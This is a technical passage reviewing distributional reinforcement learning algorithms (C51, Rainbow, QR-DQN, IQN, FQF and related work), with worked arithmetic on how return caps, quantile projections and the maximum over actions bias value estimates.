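In a game that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the true return at γ = 0.99 is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. C51's estimate cannot exceed 10, because the mean of a distribution cannot exceed its largest atom. The estimate rises until all the probability is on the atom at 10. Each target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, which C51 cuts back to 10, so the estimate stays 90 too low however long the agent trains. On Atari, the true return exceeds 10 once the agent collects more than about one clipped point every ten steps.

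Clipping returns at 10 can lower estimates even when the correct mean is below 10. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the best action in the next state returns 8 or 10 with equal probability. The correct mean of the target is 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.91. The outcome of 8 moves to 8.92, but the outcome of 10 is clipped from 10.9 to 10, so the mean of the projected target is 9.46.

Near the limit, the agent also has trouble distinguishing good actions from better ones. If the next state has an estimated return of 10, an action with no reward has a target of 9.9, and an action with a reward of 1 has a target of 10.9, which is clipped to 10. The targets then differ by 0.1 instead of 1.

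How much C51 can overestimate a return depends on where the true return lies relative to its range. In the simple model of bootstrapping, an excess of 0.1 per step grows to 9.9 in ordinary Q-learning at γ = 0.99. With its highest atom at 10, C51 can overestimate a true return of 5 by at most 5 and a true return of 9 by at most 1, and it must underestimate a true return of 100. The cap gives no protection when the true return is well inside the range, and *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) assumes that distributional agents inherit the overestimation of Q-learning, which it counters with a second critic. The cap does prevent estimates from growing without bound. For this reason, the survey *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) calls it unclear how much C51 still needs a target network, though practitioners believe that one helps slightly.

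An ordinary Q-learning agent could keep its values within the same limits, without learning a distribution, by clipping its targets to between −10 and 10. But a similar limit made DQN worse in most games, so the cap alone does not explain why C51 plays well.

Bellemare and colleagues also tested an agent with only two atoms, one at each end of the range, which they called the Bernoulli algorithm. A distribution on two fixed atoms is determined by the probability of the upper one, which is the mean on another scale. The Bernoulli agent is therefore in effect a Q-learning agent with a cap on its values and a cross-entropy loss. It beat DQN in three of five games and was notably more robust in *Asterix*, one of the games in which van Hasselt and colleagues had seen DQN's scores fall as its value estimates rose sharply. Five games are weak evidence, but the result suggests that the cap and the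 loss together can stabilize an agent that learns only the mean. Scores in the same five games rose with the number of atoms, and the 51-atom agent beat DQN in all five.

### The Atari scores

Bellemare and colleagues picked the range of ±10 from preliminary runs on those five games and then used it for all 57 Atari games. As percentages of a human player's score, the results were:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human level | Games above DQN |
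|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 228 | 79 | 24 | – |
| Double DQN | 307 | 118 | 33 | 43 |
| C51 | 701 | 178 | 40 | 50 |

In 2017 these were among the best results on the benchmark, and C51 reached them without any of the other improvements to DQN then in use. The first published version gave a higher mean, 1,010 per cent. According to the erratum, this was because the test episodes in one game, *Atlantis*, had run past the usual 30-minute limit. *Atlantis* still raises the corrected mean considerably, since C51 scored 5,199 per cent on it. The comparison also used each agent's best evaluation during training. The best of many noisy scores is too high for the same reason that the largest of many noisy Q-values is, but this applies to all three agents.

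Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) reimplemented C51 in *Rainbow* and measured a median score of 164 per cent, against 117 for the published Double DQN. C51's lead was much smaller, at 125 per cent against 110, when games began from positions taken from human play, which penalises an agent that has only learned its own routine. High scores do not show that the value estimates are accurate, which has to be checked by comparing the estimates with the returns.

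### Rainbow with and without double Q-learning

Hessel and colleagues made that comparison as part of a larger study. Their agent, Rainbow, combines C51 with five other extensions of DQN:

- double Q-learning, in the form that Double DQN uses
- prioritised replay, which trains more often on steps with a large loss
- a dueling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action
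- multi-step targets, which add up three real rewards before bootstrapping
- noisy layers in the network, which replace random actions as the source of exploration

Rainbow reached a median human-normalized score of 223 per cent. "Rainbow: Combining Improvements in Deep Reinforcement Learning" measured what each part contributed by removing one at a time and retraining the agent on all 57 Atari games.

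Removing double Q-learning made little difference to the median score, helping in some games and hurting in others. This is odd if overestimation is a serious problem for such an agent. Hessel and colleagues therefore compared the trained agents' predictions with the discounted returns they obtained, computed from clipped rewards. The actual returns were often above 10, outside the range of the atoms, so the agents underestimated them.

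They hypothesize that the limited range "counteracts the overestimation bias of Q-learning" and that double Q-learning may matter more if the range is wider. The arithmetic of the cap supports at least part of this explanation. When the true return is above 10, the cap already keeps the estimates below it, so a method that lowers them further cannot help. The effect is less clear in games where the returns stay well inside the range, because the paper describes the comparison in words and gives no figures for individual games.

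Rainbow's three-step targets may also have made double Q-learning less important. A three-step target bootstraps only once every three steps, so the recursion for the accumulated excess becomes e = γ³(e + b), where b is the overshoot of each maximum. At γ = 0.99 this gives 32.7b, compared with 99b for the one-step target. In this simple model, three-step targets remove two thirds of the overestimation even without the cap or double Q-learning. Each ablation removed only one component from the full agent, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the cap from that of the three-step target.

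Removing distributional learning from Rainbow also fails to separate the effect of the cap from that of the distribution. Hessel and colleagues replaced the 51 probabilities with a single number, which removed the fixed range too. The agent without distributions kept up for the first 40 million frames and then fell behind, mostly in games at or above human level. The missing distribution, the missing cap or the different loss function could explain the drop in performance. Training an agent with atoms from −100 to 100, with and without double Q-learning, would test their hypothesis more directly.

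### Choosing the range

If the 51 atoms have to cover −100 to 100 in such a test, the spacing grows from 0.4 to 4, and the artificial spread that the projection can add grows tenfold, to a standard deviation of about 14. Keeping the old spacing would take 501 atoms.

Outside Atari, researchers usually fit the range to the task. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the upper end is about 0 and the lower end is −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), the return of an agent that loses 1 at every step of an episode of length T. For an episode of 200 steps and γ = 0.99, the lower end is −86.6. With such a range, the cap removes only impossible estimates. But choosing the range requires knowing the scale of the rewards in advance, and *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls C51 unsuitable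 for practical use partly because the range needs readjusting whenever that scale changes. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) still uses the original projection, including the cut-off.

Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no fixed range can suit a whole training run, because returns change too much as the policy improves. They work with HL-Gauss, which also trains a histogram with a cross-entropy loss but does not learn a return distribution. It spreads the ordinary single-number target over neighbouring bins in a bell curve. Cutting off the target at the ends of the range biases its estimates too, which confirms that the bias comes from the range and not from learning a distribution. Their algorithm learns the two ends during training. It widens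 the range when too much of the spread-out target falls outside and otherwise keeps it as narrow as it can. On most simulated control tasks it matched HL-Gauss with a fixed range, and on several, chiefly the humanoid robots, it did better.

### ES-C51: averaging over the next actions

Another way to change C51 is to keep its atoms and replace the maximum. Tandon and colleagues do this because the greedy choice between actions with equal means is unstable. They cite a finding that a single gradient update of DQN changes the preferred action in around 10 per cent of states. Their variant, ES-C51, borrows from Expected Sarsa, an older algorithm whose target averages over the next actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one.

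The weights come from a softmax over the Q-values with a temperature τ:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, and at a temperature near zero it almost always takes the action with the highest value. ES-C51 mixes the return distributions of all actions in s′, weighting each by the probability that the agent chooses that action, then shifts and projects the mixture as C51 does. If there are two equally likely actions, one that always returns 0 and one that always returns 4, the mixture gives 0 or 4 with equal probability.

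Using a softmax average of the estimates instead of their maximum reduces the upward bias. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates have independent standard normal errors, the maximum is 0.56 too high on average, and the softmax average at τ = 1 is 0.36 too high. Some bias remains because an action with an upward error still gets more weight. When the actions differ in value, the average is below the value of the best policy even if the estimates are exact. For actions worth 1 and 0, it is 0.73 at τ = 1, which is the correct value for an agent that keeps choosing the worse action 27 per cent of the time.

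Tandon and colleagues lowered τ from 1 to 0.01 over the first three quarters of training, so ES-C51 gradually returned to a greedy target. They replaced ordinary C51's occasional random actions with the same softmax exploration, so that the two agents differed only in their targets. They trained both with ten random seeds on two small control problems and on ten Atari games, each in a deterministic and a stochastic version.

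ES-C51 had the higher mean score in 16 of the 22 environments. Eight of these differences were statistically significant, as were three in favour of the greedy target, and the other eleven environments showed no clear winner. With ES-C51, the score rose from 377 to 465 on CartPole and from 1,947 to 2,496 on deterministic *Phoenix*. The largest percentage gain on any game was 44 per cent, on deterministic *Qbert*, but it was not significant (p = 0.92) because the scores of ES-C51 varied so much between seeds. On stochastic *Amidar*, ES-C51 scored 36 per cent lower than the greedy target, a significant difference.

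Training lasted about a million steps, compared with 50 million (200 million frames) for the original C51, and on several games neither agent learned to play well. In the stochastic games, ES-C51 often led early but lost ground once τ had fallen close to zero, and Tandon and colleagues found the results sensitive to τ's starting value and decay. They did not compare value estimates with returns. The gains may come from less overestimation, but they could equally come from the benefit that motivated the method, a target that no longer jumps when the preferred action changes.

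## Quantile methods (QR-DQN, IQN and FQF)

Quantile methods reverse C51's design by fixing the probabilities and learning the returns that go with them. They don't need a preset range of returns, so they avoid the cap that kept C51's estimates at or below 10. The target still uses the next action with the highest mean, so the upward bias from taking the maximum remains. The mean of a few stored quantiles can also differ from the mean of the return, and this error can go in either direction.

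### Learning a quantile from samples

The quantile at fraction τ is the smallest outcome for which the probability of getting that outcome or a lower one is at least τ. If a return is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, its quantile at 0.25 is 5 and its quantile at 0.9 is 18. The median is the quantile at 0.5. The average of the quantiles over all fractions from 0 to 1 is the mean, so an agent could compute the Q-value from the full set of quantiles.

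Quantile regression, a technique more common in economics than in machine learning, estimates a quantile from samples. Let θ be the current estimate, y a new sample and u = y − θ. The loss is

ρ(u) = τu if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)|u| if u < 0.

At τ = 0.9, the quantile regression loss is 0.9 for a sample 1 above the estimate and 0.1 for a sample 1 below it. The estimate therefore rises until only a tenth of the samples lie above it, where the upward and downward updates balance.

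Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, combined this loss with bootstrapping. In the simplest version, the agent draws one return z′ from its distribution for the next state and compares the target r + γz′ with each of its estimates θ_i:

- If the target is at or above θ_i, the estimate rises by ατ_i.
- If the target is below θ_i, the estimate falls by α(1 − τ_i).

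Suppose the quantile estimates for the fractions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are 0, 2, 4 and 6. The reward is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, the return sampled for the next state is 3 and the step size α is 0.1, so the target is 3.7. The two lower estimates rise by 0.0125 and 0.0375, and the two upper ones fall by 0.0375 and 0.0125. Their mean stays at 3, although an ordinary update of the mean towards 3.7 would have raised it to 3.07.

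The size of each step depends on τ and α but not on the distance to the target. If the target had been 370, the four estimates would have risen by 0.05 on average and the ordinary estimate by 36.7. One extreme sample therefore distorts the estimates only slightly, but the agent learns about a rare, very large return only from how often it occurs.

### QR-DQN

QR-DQN, the agent that Dabney and colleagues built on this rule, represents the return of each action with N atoms of probability 1/N and learns where they lie. On Atari they used N = 200. One update works as follows:

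1. The target network outputs 200 returns for every action in s′. QR-DQN averages them and selects the action a* with the highest average.
2. It multiplies each of the 200 returns of a* by γ and adds the reward.
3. It compares each of the 200 predicted returns for action a in s with all 200 target returns, and adds up the quantile losses of these 40,000 pairs.
4. It adjusts the main network by gradient descent to lower that sum.

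The i-th of N atoms learns the quantile at (2i − 1)/(2N), the midpoint of its share of the probability. With four atoms, these fractions are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, as in the example above. Each atom is then the median of one of N equally probable slices of the distribution. This placement minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the distribution and N equally weighted atoms.

C51's designers had found that the Wasserstein distance does not work as a training loss, because its gradients on samples are biased. Dabney and colleagues showed that this is also true for quantile distributions. The quantile regression loss is minimized by the same atoms as the Wasserstein distance, but its gradients on samples are unbiased. Dabney and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed policy, each round of Bellman update and quantile projection shrinks the largest gap between two sets of quantile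 estimates to at most γ times its size. Repeated rounds therefore converge to a single solution, though its atoms need not be the exact quantiles of the true return.

QR-DQN has no preset range, so its atoms can move to wherever the returns are. In the game that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its estimate can reach the true return of 100, but it can also rise to 150 because there is no fixed upper bound to limit overestimation.

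The plain quantile loss pushes equally hard however close the estimate is to its target. Dabney and colleagues suspected that this would hamper a neural network, so they also tested a smoothed version, the quantile Huber loss:

- If |u| ≤ κ, the loss is the weight times u²/2.
- If |u| > κ, the loss is the weight times κ(|u| − κ/2).

The weight is still τ when the target is above the estimate and 1 − τ when it is below. With κ = 1, an error of 0.3 produces a gradient 0.3 times as large as under the plain quantile loss. With κ = 1 and a single atom, the quantile Huber loss is the same as DQN's loss, apart from a constant factor.

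On 57 Atari games, QR-DQN reached a median score of 199 per cent of human level with the plain loss and 211 per cent with the Huber version, compared with 178 per cent for C51. In a later comparison averaged over three runs, the Huber version's median was 193 per cent.

### Storing quantiles can shift the mean

C51's projection preserves the mean of any target inside its range, but the quantile projection can change it. Suppose a return is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1. With four atoms, the midpoints 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are all below 0.9, so all four quantiles are 0 and the estimated mean is 0. With ten atoms, the highest midpoint is 0.95, whose quantile is 10. The other nine quantiles are 0, so the estimated mean is 10/10 = 1.

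If the return is −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the mean is −1. The four midpoints are all above 0.1, so the quantiles are again 0 and the agent overestimates the value by 1. A quantile agent with few atoms thus tends to underestimate the value when large gains are rare and overestimate it when large losses are rare, as with the occasional fall of a walking robot. If the distribution is symmetric, the errors on the two sides cancel and the mean is exact.

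Adding atoms does not reduce the error steadily. With six atoms the highest midpoint is 0.917, so one atom in six is at 10 and the mean is 1.67. The agent now overestimates the return instead of underestimating it, as it did with four atoms. At 200 atoms the error in this example is zero, but no atom represents an outcome at the top of the distribution if its probability is below 1 in 400. Outcomes slightly more likely than that can be overestimated. A return of 100 with probability 0.003 has a mean of 0.3, but the estimate with 200 atoms is 0.5.

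Bootstrapping can enlarge the error. Suppose a state always leads back to itself, each step pays −10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The true value is −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. With four atoms that all start at 0, the target is 0 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Its four quantiles are again 0, so the estimate stays at 0, which is 10 too high. The maximum doesn't contribute to this overestimation because there is only one action.

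The Huber version has a shift of its own, which more atoms do not remove. Take a return of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 0.1. With κ = 1, every error lies in the squared part of the loss, and the best position for the atom at fraction τ is

θ = 0.1τ / (0.1τ + 0.9(1 − τ)).

Four such atoms average 0.17, and the average approaches 0.18 as the number of atoms grows. Both DQN's loss and the plain loss with ten atoms give the correct 0.1. For a return of −1 with probability 0.1, the Huber atoms average about −0.18, which is too low. Near this scale, the Huber loss therefore overvalues rare gains, and the plain loss with few atoms misses them.

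DQN's loss is not always better. When the return is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the loss is lowest at an estimate of about 0.11, well below the mean of 1, because it grows only linearly for large errors.

These shifts depend on the skew of the return, the number of atoms and the loss, whereas the bias of the maximum depends on errors in the estimates and on how close the actions are in value. An agent that undervalues rare good outcomes may overestimate less in some games, but it will overestimate more where the rare outcomes are bad, so the quantile projection does not remedy overestimation.

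### IQN: fractions drawn at random

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed fractions with random ones. The IQN network takes a fraction τ as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that fraction for every action. It converts τ into a vector using cosine functions and multiplies this vector, element by element, with the features computed from the screen. One network can therefore output any quantile, and the accuracy of the distribution depends on the network's size and training instead of the number of outputs.

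To choose an action, IQN draws 32 fractions between 0 and 1 and averages the quantiles at those fractions. This average is unbiased if the learned quantile function is correct. In the windfall example, each draw has a one-in-ten chance of returning 10, so the average has an expected value of 1, but its standard deviation is 3/√32 ≈ 0.53.

The maximum could make this sampling noise a new source of overestimation, but IQN draws a new set of fractions for the returns in the target. The noise that makes an action look best therefore does not enter the action's value. Double Q-learning separates the choice of action from its value for all errors, whereas IQN does so only for its own sampling noise. Errors in the learned quantile function affect both the choice and the value, as they do in DQN.

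On six games, IQN reached about three times DQN's score by the end of training even when its loss used only one fraction for the prediction and one for the target. More fractions sped up early learning, but using more than eight of each hardly changed the final score. Dabney and colleagues had expected that IQN might do no better than DQN with a single fraction for the prediction, which would have supported the idea that distributional agents gain from predicting many quantities at once. The result weakens this auxiliary-task explanation, although an IQN network with one fraction per update still has to learn all the quantiles over the course of training.

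Instead of choosing the action with the highest mean, IQN can draw its fractions mostly from the lower end, which makes it prefer actions whose bad outcomes are mild. Two such cautious settings clearly beat the ordinary agent in *Asterix* and *Assault*, though the more cautious one did somewhat worse in two other games. Dabney and colleagues did not establish why, but suggested that caution may help an agent stay alive longer. The improvement may also come from less overestimation, because any action other than the one with the highest mean gives a lower target, but they did not compare values with returns.

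### FQF: learned fractions

*Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduces FQF, an agent that learns which quantile fractions to use. FQF adds a small network that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 32 slices of unequal width for each state and action. Each atom's probability is the width of its slice, and the Q-value is the average of the atoms weighted by these probabilities.

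The added network learns by moving the boundaries between slices. It cannot compute the Wasserstein distance to the true distribution, which is unknown, but the derivative of that distance at a boundary τ_i has a simple form:

2F⁻¹(τ_i) − F⁻¹(upper midpoint) − F⁻¹(lower midpoint)

Here F⁻¹ is the quantile function, and the midpoints are those of the slices on either side of the boundary. FQF uses its current estimate of F⁻¹. The boundary stops moving when its quantile is halfway between the two neighbouring atoms.

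Unequal slices can represent the windfall exactly with four atoms. Boundaries at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give three atoms at 0 and one at 10 with probability 0.1, so the mean is 1. But FQF starts from equal slices, and with four of them every quantile in the formula is 0, so the derivative is 0 and the boundaries don't move. Yang and colleagues could not guarantee that the fractions converge.

Yang and colleagues compared the agents on 55 Atari games, with scores as percentages of a human player's:

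| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 221 | 79 | 24 |
| C51 | 701 | 178 | 40 |
| QR-DQN | 902 | 193 | 41 |
| IQN | 1,112 | 218 | 39 |
| Rainbow | 1,213 | 227 | 42 |
| FQF | 1,426 | 272 | 44 |

The C51 figures are identical to those published for 57 games, so the rows may not cover quite the same games. The mean also depends heavily on single games. In the paper's single-run scores, FQF made 876,460 points in *Chopper Command* and IQN made 16,836. That difference alone adds about 238 percentage points to a mean over 55 games, while FQF's total lead over IQN in the mean is 314 percentage points. Its lead in the median, 54 percentage points, is less sensitive to such outliers.

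On six games, FQF beat IQN whether both used 8, 32 or 64 fractions, but both did worse with 64 than with 32. FQF trains about 20 per cent more slowly than IQN. Yang and colleagues left open how a more accurate distribution would affect the agent's policy.

These scores are no longer the best. FQF's record was only among agents that do not spread their training over many machines, and agents that do were already ahead in 2019. Work on quantiles has since turned to how the distribution is represented. The quantile estimates of QR-DQN, IQN and FQF can cross, so that the 0.6 quantile comes out below the 0.5 quantile. Crossing does not affect QR-DQN's Q-value, which is an average and so does not depend on order, but it distorts any measure of spread. According to *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025), later variants force the quantiles into the right order. A more recent variant, the implicit expectile-quantile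 network, learns quantiles together with expectiles, which minimize an asymmetric squared loss.

### Reading the mean off noisy quantiles

*Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) divides the error in a Q-value computed from learned quantiles into three parts: the mismatch between prediction and training target, the error from learning on limited samples of next states, and the error from the quantile projection.

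Kuang and colleagues prove that a single projection moves the mean by at most 2R/(N(1 − γ)), where N is the number of atoms and rewards lie between −R and R. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 200 atoms, the bound is 1. They acknowledge that it does not account for repeated projections. If errors of that size all went in the same direction, bootstrapping could add them up to about 100, the largest possible return, so the bound does not rule out a large error after many updates. It does show that the error from one projection shrinks to zero as the number of atoms grows. The other two parts do not, and they make the Q-value noisy.

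Kuang and colleagues argue that the noise is worst where the agent sees few samples, chiefly in the tails. QR-DQN gives every quantile the same weight in the mean, so the noisy tails count as much as the well-estimated middle. Their estimator, the quantiled expansion mean (QEM), gives the tails less weight and uses an assumption about the shape of the distribution. It rests on the Cornish-Fisher expansion, which writes any quantile in terms of the mean μ, the standard deviation σ, the skewness s and the kurtosis k:

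quantile at τ ≈ μ + σ [ z + (z² − 1)s/6 + (z³ − 3z)k/24 ]

Here z is the quantile of the standard normal distribution at the same fraction. Since z can be computed and each atom gives an estimate of the left side, an agent can fit the unknown quantities by weighted linear regression. The fitted μ is its Q-value.

The paper states that QEM has a lower variance than the plain average when the errors are independent and normally distributed with unequal variances, but its printed variance formula contains the error variances where their inverses belong. A weaker result still holds for the version with only μ and σ. The plain average of evenly spaced quantiles is an unbiased linear estimate in that model. By the Gauss-Markov theorem, a regression with the right weights has the lowest variance of all such estimates, so its variance is at most that of the plain average.

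The right weights are unknown in practice. On Atari, Kuang and colleagues assumed that the errors in the lowest and highest tenth of the fractions have 1.5 times the variance of the others. If that were exactly true, the variance would be 1.10/N for the plain average and 1.07/N for the two-term regression, a reduction of less than 3 per cent. The gain could be larger if the tails are noisier than assumed. Less noise in the Q-values would also reduce the upward bias from taking the maximum, but only in proportion to the noise's standard deviation, which falls by about 1 per cent in this calculation.

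QEM also cannot recover information lost in the projection. In the windfall example with four atoms, all the learned quantiles are 0, so the regression fits a mean of 0. QEM's assumption about the shape of the return distribution can add further error when that distribution is far from normal.

One small test problem has two actions, with exponentially distributed rewards that average 1.2 and 1. The plain average of the quantile estimates undervalued the better action, overvalued the worse one and so picked the wrong action, while QEM picked the right one. The quantile projection cannot explain the overestimate of the worse action, because it lowers the mean of a distribution with a long right tail. Noise in the tail estimates is the more likely cause, as Kuang and colleagues argue.

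Kuang and colleagues also tested the estimator on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid on which the agent slides at random and earns 1 for reaching the goal. With 128 atoms and ten seeds, QEM's value estimates converged on average to the correct value, while the plain average's estimates did not quite converge to it. Both agents found the best first move. For this test, however, they set the weights using the true return distribution, which an agent would not know.

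For larger tasks they report learning curves. In six Atari games, QEM learned faster early in training than QR-DQN and reached better scores. Adding it to IQN helped in most cases, with slightly faster learning. On six simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with five seeds each, they added it to the quantile-based Distributional Soft Actor-Critic of Ma and colleagues. The combination scored higher and learned more steadily than that method alone, which already beat ordinary Soft Actor-Critic. A better score may come from less noisy values, but the curves do not show whether the values were closer to the returns.

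### What the original papers measured

None of the papers that introduced QR-DQN, IQN and FQF measured overestimation. The IQN and FQF papers report game scores, and Yang and colleagues also use a toy example to test how well FQF fits a known distribution.

Dabney and colleagues compared QR-DQN's learning rule with true values in 2017, but only for a fixed policy. Their agent crossed two rooms of a windy grid to a goal worth 1, and they estimated the true return distribution from 1,000 trial runs. With 32 atoms, the quantile rule's mean converged to the correct value for the starting state, as did the estimate from ordinary value learning. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no maximum over actions, so this test could not have revealed the bias that the maximum causes.

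Dabney and colleagues expected QR-DQN to overestimate values much as DQN does, because its loss and Bellman update resemble DQN's, and they proposed combining it with methods such as Double DQN. Such a combination would also test Hessel and colleagues' explanation for why double Q-learning helped Rainbow only slightly, which is that Rainbow's limited range of returns counteracts overestimation. QR-DQN has no such limit, so if the explanation is right, double Q-learning should help it more than it helped Rainbow.

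## When the two approaches learn the same mean

For one group of distributional algorithms, a short proof shows that the mean estimates equal those of ordinary Q-learning after every update, so their overestimation does not need to be measured separately. Lyle and colleagues set out the general argument in 2019 for agents that store their estimates in a table and, under an extra assumption, for agents that use linear features. Learning a distribution does not by itself remove the upward bias in these agents.

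### Two learners, one stream of experience

Lyle and colleagues compare a mean learner, which stores one Q-value for every state and action, with a distribution learner, which stores a return distribution. Both receive the same transitions in the same order, so neither can benefit from luckier samples. Two update rules are expectation-equivalent if learners that start with the same means still have the same means after any number of steps, whatever the transitions. Two algorithms can converge to the same values, or agree on average over many runs, without meeting this requirement.

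In the earlier Q-learning example, the current estimate was 5, the reward 1, the highest estimate in the next state 6, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, which gave a new estimate of 5.14. A distribution learner with the same means might predict a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability for the current action, and 2 or 10 with equal probability for the best next action. Its target is then 2.8 or 10 with equal probability. It gives this target a weight of 0.1 and its old distribution a weight of 0.9, so it now predicts 0 with probability 0.45, 2.8 with probability 0.05 and 10 with probability 0.5. The mean is again 0.14 + 5 = 5.14.

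### The proof

Let Q_t and Z_t be the two learners' estimates after t steps, and suppose the mean of Z_t(s, a) equals Q_t(s, a) for every state s and action a. Both learners now receive a transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r.

1. The distribution learner looks for the action a* with the highest mean in s′. Its means are the mean learner's Q-values, so both find the same action.
2. It shrinks and shifts the distribution of a*. The result has the mean r + γQ_t(s′, a*), which is r + γ max Q_t(s′, a′).
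3. It projects the result onto its atoms, which leaves the mean unchanged.
4. It mixes the projected target into the old distribution with weight α. The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means, so the new mean is (1 − α)Q_t(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q_t(s′, a′)].

The last expression is the Q-learning update, which equals Q_{t+1}(s, a). Neither learner changes any other entry, so the means agree everywhere after step t + 1. Since they agreed at the start, they agree at every step.

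The proof relies on four conditions:

- **Equal starting means.** Learners that start from different means may still converge to the same values, but their estimates differ on the way.
- **A projection that preserves the mean.** The categorical projection does this for every target inside its range.
- **A range that covers every possible return.** If rewards lie between −R and R, the atoms must extend to at least R/(1 − γ) in both directions. With rewards of up to 1, C51's range of ±10 is wide enough only if γ is at most 0.9.
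- **Mixture updates.** The learner must average the old distribution with the target. C51 takes a gradient step instead.

Lyle and colleagues prove the result first for exact updates under a fixed policy, and then for sampled transitions with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the next action the agent actually takes. A corollary extends the exact version to the optimality operator, which takes the maximum over next actions. The sampled version with a maximum, proved above, dates from 2018, when Rowland and colleagues observed that the means in categorical Q-learning follow ordinary Q-learning exactly, so its convergence theorem applies to them. Once every mean is within half the smallest gap between a best and a second-best action of its optimal value, the learner always selects the optimal action. It is then evaluating a fixed policy, and Rowland and colleagues had already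 proved that the distributions converge in that case.

The same induction applies to the one-step variant of Achab and colleagues, which puts all the target's probability on the single value r + γ max Q(s′, a′) before projecting. When values are stored in a table, ordinary Q-learning, categorical Q-learning and the one-step variant therefore have identical means, although the two distributional methods store very different distributions.

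### The same overestimation on every run

In the earlier example, a state has ten actions that are all worth 0. If the mean learner's estimates have independent standard normal errors, the largest estimate is 1.54 too high on average. The distribution learner's ten distributions may have any shape, but their means are the same ten numbers, so it selects the same action and its target contains the same maximum. The two learners match on every run, so if the largest estimate is 2.3 for one, it is 2.3 for the other. Bootstrapping then passes the same excess on to earlier states.

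Letting the agents choose their own actions makes no difference. Agents that explore by occasionally acting at random, or by a softmax over their Q-values, base their choices on the means alone. If they use the same random numbers, they take the same actions and generate the same experience.

The proof also rules out two of the proposed benefits of distributional learning in this setting, lower variance and less chattering between actions. Lyle and colleagues point out that the two learners' estimates have the same variance because they are identical on every run. The preferred action therefore also changes equally often for both learners.

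A distribution learner that keeps two tables of distributions likewise has the same means as ordinary double Q-learning, so it also tends to underestimate values.

Döring and colleagues therefore treat plain distributional Q-learning as the method that overestimates. Their own method blends the plain distributional target with the double Q-learning target, and uses the spread of the learned distributions only to set the weights of the blend.

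### Linear features

A table is impossible when there are too many states, so many agents describe each state and action by a list of numbers, its features φ. A linear mean learner has a list of weights θ and estimates the Q-value as θ·φ, the sum of each weight times its feature. Lyle and colleagues' linear distribution learner has one list of weights w_i for each atom z_i and uses it to predict a cumulative probability, the probability that the return is at most z_i:

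F_i = w_i·φ

If K atoms are spaced 1 apart and the highest cumulative probability is 1, the mean of the distribution is

mean = z_K − (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_{K−1}).

For example, if 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, the cumulative probabilities at 0 and 1 are 1/3 and 2/3, so the mean is 2 − (1/3 + 2/3) = 1. The mean is linear in the cumulative probabilities, which are linear in the weights.

After a transition from a state and action with features φ_t, the learner moves each w_i by α(F′_i − F_i)φ_t, where F′_i is the projected target's cumulative probability. For any other state and action with features φ, this changes F_i by α(F′_i − F_i)(φ_t·φ). Adding up these changes shows that the mean there changes by

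α(target mean − old mean)(φ_t·φ).

The linear mean learner's estimate changes by the same amount as the distributional learner's mean, so its update spreads to similar states in the same way. The two learners' means therefore agree everywhere, even if the features are too crude to describe the return distributions well.

In the linear case, the predicted probabilities aren't constrained to be positive or to sum to 1. Negative probabilities don't affect the proof, but the proof requires the probabilities to sum to 1 for every state and action at the start. The updates then keep the sum at 1. If the probabilities in the next state sum to only 0.9, shifting them by a reward of 1 raises the target's mean by 0.9 instead of 1, so the learner undercounts the reward.

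Peng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a similar algorithm that always keeps the total at 1. They show that, with linear features, it can estimate the return distributions of a fixed policy to a given accuracy with as many transitions as linear temporal-difference (TD) learning, the counterpart of Q-learning for a fixed policy, needs for the means alone. This number does not grow with the number of atoms. The result does not imply that the means are any more accurate.

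### How the equality breaks

Practical agents violate at least one of the conditions. Their means then differ from those of Q-learning, but the difference can go either way.

Taking gradients with respect to the probabilities can break the equality. Each step of the linear algorithm adjusts the cumulative probabilities to reduce the squared Cramér distance between prediction and target, and with a suitable step size this is the mixture update. Adjusting each atom's probability instead gives a different result. Lyle and colleagues use a prediction of 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3 each and a target of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both means are 1, so Q-learning would change nothing. A gradient step with a step size of 0.3 lowers the probability of 1 from 0.33 to 0.23 and leaves the others unchanged, so the mean falls to 0.9 and the probabilities no longer sum to 1. With a target that is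 certain to be 1, the same step raises the mean to 1.2. Rescaling the probabilities would return the mean to 1 in these two symmetric examples, but Lyle and colleagues note that projecting back onto valid distributions does not restore the equality in general.

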